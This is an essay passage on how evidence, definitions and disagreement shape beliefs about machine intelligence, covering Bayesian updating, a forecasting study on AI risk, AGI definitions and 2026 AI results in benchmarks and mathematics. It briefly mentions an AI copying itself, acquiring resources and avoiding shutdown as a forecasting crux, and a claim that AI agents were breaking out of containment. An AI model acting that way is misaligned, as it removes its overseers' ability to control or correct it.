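The first sceptic's odds go from 1 to 19 to 18 to 19, which is nearly even, but the second sceptic's hardly move. In this invented example, the second sceptic needn't be stubborn or bad at reasoning, because the performance was roughly what that person expected. The second sceptic would need about 25 roughly independent pieces of evidence of the same strength to reach even odds. A string of similar machines wouldn't provide them, because anyone who explains the first success as imitation will expect the other machines to succeed too.

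Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. People who call machine intelligence impossible sound as if they hold such a prior, and Feser comes close to it by refusing to count a machine's successes against his argument. But many of them would probably admit a small chance that they are mistaken, and evidence could then change their view. Someone who starts at one in a million would need only five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, to get past even odds.

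A definition can also change how much later evidence counts. If the second sceptic agreed that "intelligent" means performing well at a broad range of tasks, the 0.8 would fall to zero, because any machine that performed that way would be intelligent by definition. The same demonstration would then settle whether machines can be intelligent in that sense. But the sceptic would have agreed to a different claim, and could still doubt the original one.

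### When a definition should move someone

A definition can sometimes change someone's mind without supplying new facts about machines, because people, unlike the ideal reasoner that Bayes's rule describes, don't see every consequence of their beliefs.

A person might be 80% sure that intelligence is nothing more than success at many kinds of task, and give a 60% chance that a computer will one day succeed at them as well as people do. They might also give only a 5% chance that a machine will one day be intelligent. The first two claims together imply the third, and the chance that both are true is at least 80% + 60% − 100% = 40%, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. Someone who has never tried to define intelligence might not notice the inconsistency until they read someone else's definition.

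The definition doesn't determine which number should change, though. This person might raise the 5%, or might decide that intelligence is more than success at tasks. Legg and Hutter's equation could easily lead some readers to the second conclusion by making them realise how much they think it leaves out.

A successful formalisation is weak evidence that a concept is tractable. Someone who thought intelligence was too mysterious for mathematics might consider a good equation 1.1 times as likely if machines can have intelligence as if they can't. If they had thought machine intelligence 5% likely to be possible, the equation would raise that to about 5.5%. But they would first have to agree that the equation was good, which many sceptics deny. By the same reasoning, decades of failure to agree on a definition should count slightly against machine intelligence.

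### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities are equal, even if the two people never explain their reasons. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

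For example, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob have to estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose the card is the 1.

1. Ann knows the card is 1 or 2, so she announces a probability of 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same about the upper pair.
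2. Bob knows the card is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces 1/3. Ann can now tell that it isn't a 4, but she already knew that.
3. Ann announces 1/2 again. If she had been looking at the upper pair, she would now know that the card was the 3 and would have said 0. So Bob rules out the 3 and changes his answer to 1/2.

Ann and Bob now agree, although neither has told the other what they saw. Bob changed his mind because he treated Ann's opinion as evidence about facts she knew and he didn't.

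This would work in the dispute about machine intelligence only if the two sides had the same priors, and they don't. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which considers whether Aumann's result could help people with conflicting judgements, calls this assumption particularly problematic. The assumption also requires more than the same starting probability. The two sceptics in the earlier example both started at 5%, but they don't have the same prior in Aumann's sense, which includes how probable each of them considers every possible piece of evidence. Ann and Bob, by contrast, agreed from the start about how the game worked and what each possible announcement would mean.

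Common knowledge is missing too. Everyone in the field may know that Searle thought programs can't understand anything, but the theorem also requires them to take his opinion as an honest and rational response to what he knew. Hutter suspects pessimists of a defence mechanism, and some sceptics suspect optimists of hype. People who explain an opponent's opinion this way have little reason to learn from it. And when the two sides mean different things by "intelligent", the theorem doesn't apply, because they aren't giving probabilities for the same event.

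The economist Ziv Hellman later showed that people whose priors are nearly the same must nearly agree once their opinions are common knowledge. This may apply to two AI researchers with similar training. It gives little reason to expect agreement between Feser, who thinks the intellect is immaterial, and a functionalist who thinks it is a kind of computation.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

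People who disagree sometimes disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Both groups said they had become more confident in what they already believed.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people who follow Bayes's rule perfectly can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. Many researchers have taken this kind of result as proof that people are irrational. The paper uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others. If only the disputed claim affects how probable the evidence is, and two people agree about those probabilities, the evidence must move both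 of them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about it.

Suppose a company says its new program can do any office job, but refuses to let outsiders test it. An optimist gives the company's claim a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 40%. They agree on how likely a refusal would be in each of four situations:

| Company's usual reason for refusing tests | If the program is as good as it says | If it isn't |
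|---|---|---|
| Protecting trade secrets | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hiding flaws | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The optimist is 90% sure that the company is the sort that protects trade secrets, and the sceptic is 90% sure it is the sort that hides flaws. For the optimist, the chance of a refusal is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 if the program is good and 0.44 if it isn't. For the sceptic, the two numbers are swapped. After the refusal, both correctly update their probability that the program is good, the optimist from 60% up to 72% and the sceptic from 40% down to 28%.

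Jern and colleagues also describe cases in which two people with opposing beliefs should both become less sure. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier version of the work, Jern, Chang and Kemp ran simulations and found that polarisation was fairly common among the models they considered. The simulations show that polarisation doesn't prove irrationality, but they can't show how often real people polarise for good reasons. The students in the death-penalty experiment may have looked harder for faults in the study they disliked.

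According to Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, standard Bayesian assumptions require people's current opinion to match their own estimate of what they will rationally think later. The sceptic in the example is at 40% and thinks there is a 63% chance that the company will refuse tests, which would lower that figure to 28%. For the average to stay at 40%, the sceptic must be prepared to go up to about 61% if the company allows the tests. Jern and colleagues' explanation therefore doesn't cover a sceptic about machine intelligence who can predict that every new result, good or bad, will leave them more sceptical, or an enthusiast who becomes more enthusiastic whatever happens.

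Dorst thinks even predictable polarisation can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious what the rational response would be. Much of the evidence about machine intelligence seems ambiguous in this way. People disagree about how much a fluent conversation or a new proof shows about intelligence, and they may have good reason to be unsure of their own judgement.

### Disagreement between equals

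Apart from the evidence about machines, the fact that an intelligent, well-informed person disagrees is also evidence, and philosophers differ over how much it should count.

David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who each work out in their heads what everyone owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people think both should become much less confident until they have checked. Christensen and Adam Elga generalise from cases like this to the *conciliatory* view that people should give an equal's opinion about as much weight as their own. On this view, a sceptic who is 5% confident in a claim and an equally qualified believer who is 95% confident would both move to around 50%.

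Thomas Kelly at first defended a *steadfast* view, on which a sceptic who actually reasoned well from the evidence has no reason to change their mind just because the believer disagrees. This is hard to use as advice, because both of them think they reasoned well. Kelly later proposed a compromise, the *total evidence* view, which counts both the original arguments and the disagreement about them as evidence. Both people should then revise their opinions to some extent, but the one who reasoned better should revise less. Other philosophers hold that the same evidence can rationally support more than one opinion. On this *permissive* view, two people with different but reasonable priors may both be entitled to keep their opinions.

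The conciliatory view asks people to defer only to those they consider equals, so it need not lead both sides of the dispute about machines to suspend judgment. Elga discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and most related moral questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about so much that neither considers the other equally reliable on the subject. Functionalists and followers of Searle are in a similar position. They disagree about whether the Chinese room understands, whether an emulated brain would, and whether Block's table is a fair counterexample, so each side can point to what looks like a long record of mistakes by the other.

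Christensen would reply that people have to judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the disputed arguments. That seems right for the restaurant bill, where people have a record of past arithmetic to go on. On machine intelligence, setting aside everything in dispute leaves little to judge by except general signs of intelligence and care, which plenty of people on both sides show. It also matters how wild the opponent's answer seems. If the friend had said that everyone owed $450, more than the entire bill, it would be reasonable to assume that the friend had made a mistake. Some people react in much this way to the claim that no machine could ever think, and others to the suggestion that an enormous table of answers might be intelligent.

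The conciliatory view also implies that its supporters should be less confident in it, because other philosophers who seem to be their equals reject it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when people who disagree about AI risk argue carefully for two months. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the people who were worried. The study therefore did not test how people who are sceptical of AI in principle would respond, but it is good evidence of how little discussion can move thoughtful people who start far apart.

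The project had 22 participants. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. All 11 sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in a forecasting tournament the year before. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these worried participants.

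The organisers asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants then read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for *cruxes*, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

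| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence probably had little to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

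The participants understood each other well enough that, in a final survey, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them. Differences in their expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

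Two participants' forecasts on this question show why. A sceptic with the alias Flint would have gone from 1.1% to 1.3% if METR found such abilities, and a worried participant called Riley from 30% to 35%. Their odds would have risen by similar factors, about 1.2 for Flint and 1.3 for Riley, although Riley's change is far larger in percentage points. They would have treated the finding as similarly strong evidence and still disagreed enormously, because they started so far apart. They also disagreed about how likely the finding was, with Flint giving it a 1% chance and Riley 55%.

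Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to longer-term expectations. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how likely it was to develop goals that would lead it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

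This disagreement rested on differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal for others. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone, while the worried participants thought it extraordinary that people would survive alongside machines much cleverer than themselves.

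The two groups also trusted different people. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from hearing that alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what its designers intend, had changed their minds, though that question was among the most informative for the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that the groups began with different priors and didn't get much new evidence from talking to each other, which is what a Bayesian would expect.

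The forecasting study was small, its organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and nobody knows how well anyone can forecast events so far ahead. Other kinds of structured argument seem somewhat better at changing beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists had collected new data together, while the forecasters mostly exchanged arguments.

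The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. No one seems to have brought the same 22 people back, but in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the early questions from the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics came. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists 24.6%. But across all the short-term questions, people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the results couldn't show which group to trust about 2100.

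The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger and different panel. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which concerned a much worse catastrophe, but they suggest that some disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published a few weeks before, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Nobody appears to have run a similar project with people who think AGI can never exist.

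## Whether test results have persuaded sceptics where definitions did not

A sceptic can learn what machines can do from test results, but learns almost nothing about this from a definition of intelligence. There were many striking results in 2025 and 2026, and some researchers had defined AGI concretely enough to test machines against the definition. People still reached opposite conclusions, sometimes citing the same definition.

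### A definition that both camps signed

In October 2025, 33 researchers and technologists put their names to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued since the 1990s that such networks have serious limits. Marcus is sceptical of present methods, so this was a rare agreement across one of the main divides in AI.

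Legg and Hutter tried to leave humans out of their measure, but Hendrycks and colleagues started from human psychology. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on tests of mental ability. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the definition gives ten of them 10 points each. The questions are often easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models:

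| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Enthusiasts and sceptics may both have been able to sign because the score had risen 30 points in two years but was still 43 points short of 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues considered the zero for storing memories the most important result. If a model can't keep learning, users have to supply the context again in every conversation, and developers hide this weakness by letting the model read enormous amounts of text at once. The researchers expected no system to reach 100% within the next year.

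They also warned that the total could mislead, because a system might score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by averaging differently. If a system scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another, the ordinary average is 62.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 50%, and the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more, is 40%. The paper combines a range of such averages, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24% without any change in the model. As with the reference machine in Υ, somebody has to decide how much each part counts, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

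### One sentence, two verdicts

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which answered its own question with yes. This is the essay that provoked Feser's comparison with fool's gold. According to a University of California summary by Erika Johnson, the essay rejects the idea of a single decisive test and describes three levels of evidence, much as people judge one another:

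1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough for a Turing test.
2. Expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues thought the best language models had already reached the first two levels. They didn't require the third, because hardly any human would pass it.

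In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI has always meant. For the original meaning they rely on Legg and Hutter, whose definition, they say, has robustness and generalisation at its core. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues. Marcus, a sceptic about present methods, is therefore using the one-sentence summary of Legg and Hutter's equation against people who think that machines are already intelligent.

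Sceptics argue partly that machines don't yet perform well enough. A model trained on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or on very similar material, may fail when the real task differs slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate with key information missing but became unstable after small changes. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. That inference is shaky, since a capable technology can take a long time to spread, and the estimate dates from 2025.

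The rest of their case concerns how models reach their answers. In the 1960s researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

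This second argument fits badly with the appeal to Legg and Hutter, who deliberately ignored how an agent works. If their definition is the standard, a difference in method matters only when it leads to worse results. The overconfidence about news sources might lead to worse results, but in that case it belongs with the first argument.

Υ can't settle the argument either, because nobody has calculated it for a language model and "a wide range of environments" doesn't specify how wide. Chen and colleagues can therefore say that language models cope with a very wide range, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues can say that it isn't wide enough.

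### GPT-6 Astra and the tests

The dispute became much louder after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was not unreasonable to feel the AGI era had begun. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

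Huang had made a similar claim in the spring, that time with a definition. R&D World reported that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman said around the same time that he was "70 to 80% there". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and said it hadn't worked out like that at all.

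The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman on AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The society, which represents researchers who used the term long before large companies did, noted that neither he nor Huang had specified a test. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to having a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nobody had run some of these tests on Astra directly. The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

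The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzle benchmark that Chollet started. It consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from what the model could retain between moves. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it kept OpenAI's hidden record of its earlier reasoning, and the software condensed long histories. Scores in the standard set-up ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how long the model was set to reason. With the hidden record, they never fell below 96%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled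 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same kind of change to the set-up for an earlier model.

Both scores were far higher than the 0.43% and 0.18% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported for two leading models earlier in the year. The foundation had also tested about 500 members of the public. With the hidden record, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The number of moves measures how much experience a player needs to learn something new, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it now reported that it had been wrong.

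The foundation still didn't call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike much of life. According to The Next Web (2026), its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

People who had championed AGI for decades were no more united. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* two weeks after the release. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thought AGI had arrived years earlier, when language models began doing things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach thought a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, one of the field's pioneers, found that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. They disagreed even though none of them doubts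 that machines can be intelligent and all were judging the same model.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics might seem a better place to look for agreement, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. (The title is a joke at the expense of people who used to call language models stochastic parrots.)

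A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in the proof, Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones.

It followed several other results. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. In October it released a broad range of further theorems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several more from ten days in November, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and conjectures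 solved by a 16-year-old who had built an AI system on her laptop.

These results are unusually good evidence because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it the mathematical result people had most often proposed as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier theorems, a doubter could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

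Claude's share of the achievement is less clear. Alpöge says he found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together and steered towards a similar situation in the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI would have failed without the months of guidance it had from an exceptional mathematician.

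Some mathematicians objected to the proof for a different reason. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is about why something is true and that this proof doesn't explain that. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This objection is about whether people understand the proof, so despite its similarity to Searle's complaint about right answers without understanding, it isn't evidence about whether Claude understands the proof.

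The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters less to in-principle sceptics than its fame suggests. Searle's followers already assumed that a program might get everything right. Lucas and Penrose said that for each machine there is some sentence it can't prove, which is consistent with a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith have more to explain, because they predicted that machines would fail on sequences absent from their training material. They could reply that Lean proofs and the ARC games follow fixed rules, and that they never denied computers could handle logic systems of this kind. But that reply doesn't explain how a machine could search for a proof successfully. Human mathematicians find proofs with brains that Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model, yet they needed a machine to finish this one.

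The proof bears more directly on doubts about present methods, though how much it matters there depends on how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. When OpenAI released its theorems in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever". A program that searches for proofs can find out for certain whether it has succeeded, which a manager or a nurse seldom can. Yudkowsky is much more alarmed by this same feature. He expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including building better AI.

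### Who changed their minds, and about what

Most of the public changes of mind in 2026 were about when powerful AI would arrive. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. Legg, one of the inventors of Υ, made a smaller change in the same month. Huang had announced two months earlier that AGI had arrived, but Legg was still forecasting it, and Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

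Neither of them had doubted that such machines were possible, and nor had Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who wrote about the Riemann proof. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and many colleagues would have said there was no need to panic until AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving famous mathematical problems. By September he thought both had happened, so he revised his outlook.

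Some people have become more doubtful about present methods. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote an influential essay arguing that methods which exploit more computing power always outperform other methods eventually. Many readers took it as support for ever larger language models, but Sutton later praised Marcus for seeing the limits of such models early. Sutton still thought machine intelligence was achievable, but had given up on this approach to it.

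Marcus and Yann LeCun, who both doubt that language models are enough, saw the Riemann proof and kept their position. Elon Musk greeted it as the arrival of superintelligence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Readers pointed out that driverless cars already carried paying passengers, and that 17-year-olds have had 17 years of other training. One told LeCun that he reminded them of themselves in 2024, when they made fun of ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

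It is much harder to find anyone who once said that no machine could ever be intelligent and now says that one could. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long argued that a machine could think in principle, though he is sometimes mentioned as a convert because he said in 2023 that language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He was shaken because it seemed to be happening so soon, and by such unpromising means.

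No prominent in-principle sceptic seems to have announced a change of mind. This is only weak evidence that none has changed their mind, since people with a published position have a reason to keep quiet about private doubts, and the strongest results were only weeks old in early December. Feser replied to the *Nature* essay months before the Riemann proof, but like the earlier sceptic who expected good imitation all along, he has no reason to revise his argument now.

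A few people denied that the proof was correct. Singal describes a woman who said she was a graduate student in physics. She claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a fatal flaw, and she persisted after the Lean organisations had endorsed the proof. People with large followings, some of them convinced that recent AI progress is mostly hype, shared her claims. Feser and Marcus, by contrast, can accept every result and argue about its meaning. Singal himself had lost sympathy since March with people who call AI progress hype, and he credits daily use of Claude more than any single achievement.

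### What surveys show

Surveys usually ask when AGI will arrive or what will bring it about, and seldom whether it is possible. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure measures doubt about one method, which a person can hold while working on another, but journalists often quote it as evidence of doubt about AGI itself. The survey also predates Astra by a year and a half.

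The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel comes closer, because its median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement on AGI before 2100, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is impossible. But the median doesn't show how many experts with low estimates hold that belief.

The public may be more willing than specialists to believe that machines have minds. In a nationally representative American survey that the Sentience Institute ran in 2023, about one adult in five thought that some AI system was already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Sentience isn't intelligence, and small changes in wording can greatly change the answers to such questions. Still, hardly any of these people can have based their opinion on a formal definition.

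### Moving the criteria

Many AI researchers think that sceptics escape the evidence by changing the test. Playing chess, then playing Go, then holding a conversation seemed to require real intelligence, and each time a program succeeded, people decided that the task hadn't required it after all. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". Aaronson describes a "neverending shell game" in which people wrongly claim that nobody ever denied AI could do the latest thing, and say they will reconsider everything when it does the next one, though he thinks they won't.

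Psychologists have found something similar in experiments. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023) compared traits that people think AI shares, such as using language and logic, with traits that people regard as distinctively human, such as having a personality, a culture or a sense of morality. Participants read an article about either advances in AI or something unrelated, such as the remarkable abilities of trees, and then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than the other participants did.

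Santoro and Monin assigned the articles at random, so the reading probably caused the difference. Participants may have taken "essential" to mean partly "what sets us apart". That would explain why reading about machines changed how essential they considered a sense of morality, since a trait that machines share doesn't set humans apart. Otherwise, what machines can do shouldn't affect whether morality is essential to being human. The experiments also weren't about intelligence, and they recorded what ordinary readers thought shortly after reading one article. They make it plausible that some sceptics shift their criteria for comfort, but they don't show that any particular sceptic has.

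People may also change a test in good faith because they have learned something about it. Chollet's partial defence of the critics who said "that's not thinking" rests on cases like Deep Blue, which showed that a machine could win at chess and do nothing else. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are a milder example, since they showed that the benchmark measured reasoning and also how well a model could take notes.

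When sceptics change their criterion after a machine meets it, one way to tell learning from evasion is to check whether they have also become less confident in their doubt. Someone who said that only an intelligent machine could do a task, and then sees a machine do it, has lost one reason for doubt even if the task turns out to be a poor test, so their confidence should usually drop somewhat. If it stays exactly the same after chess, conversation, unfamiliar games and the Riemann hypothesis, the tests were probably never the reason for the doubt. Such sceptics are not necessarily dishonest, and Feser says openly that his reason is a different one. The charge of evasion applies to people who offer a test as their reason and then drop it.

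Another test of a new criterion is whether it would exclude most people. Marcus is a useful example because he has put his position in writing several times. He argued that the Riemann proof couldn't show that AGI had arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. But he had signed a definition that requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and hardly any well-educated adult could have done Claude's share of the work, even with Alpöge's guidance. The same definition also gives him a better argument, because it requires a system to store new long-term memories, and GPT-5 scored zero for that. If later models still can't do it, he can deny that they are AGI without changing the definition he signed.

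Forrester makes the related charge that Marcus, after helping to write a definition, moved the debate about Astra to a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus had chosen the tasks with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and the two had agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. That standard is harder to meet than the definition Marcus signed, but he had published the list before the result.

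Enthusiasts also change the criteria, usually to make them easier to meet. Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app that soon "kind of dies away" is much lower than a well-educated adult's abilities, and by September he was offering no standard at all. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. Those companies have a commercial interest in doing so, just as a critic known for doubt has an interest in maintaining that reputation.

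To stop either side from doing this, two people who expect different results have to write down the tasks, and how many successes would count, before anyone knows the outcome, as Marcus and Brundage did with their list. This can work between Marcus and an enthusiast, because they disagree about what machines will do, but followers of Searle have no task to put on such a list.
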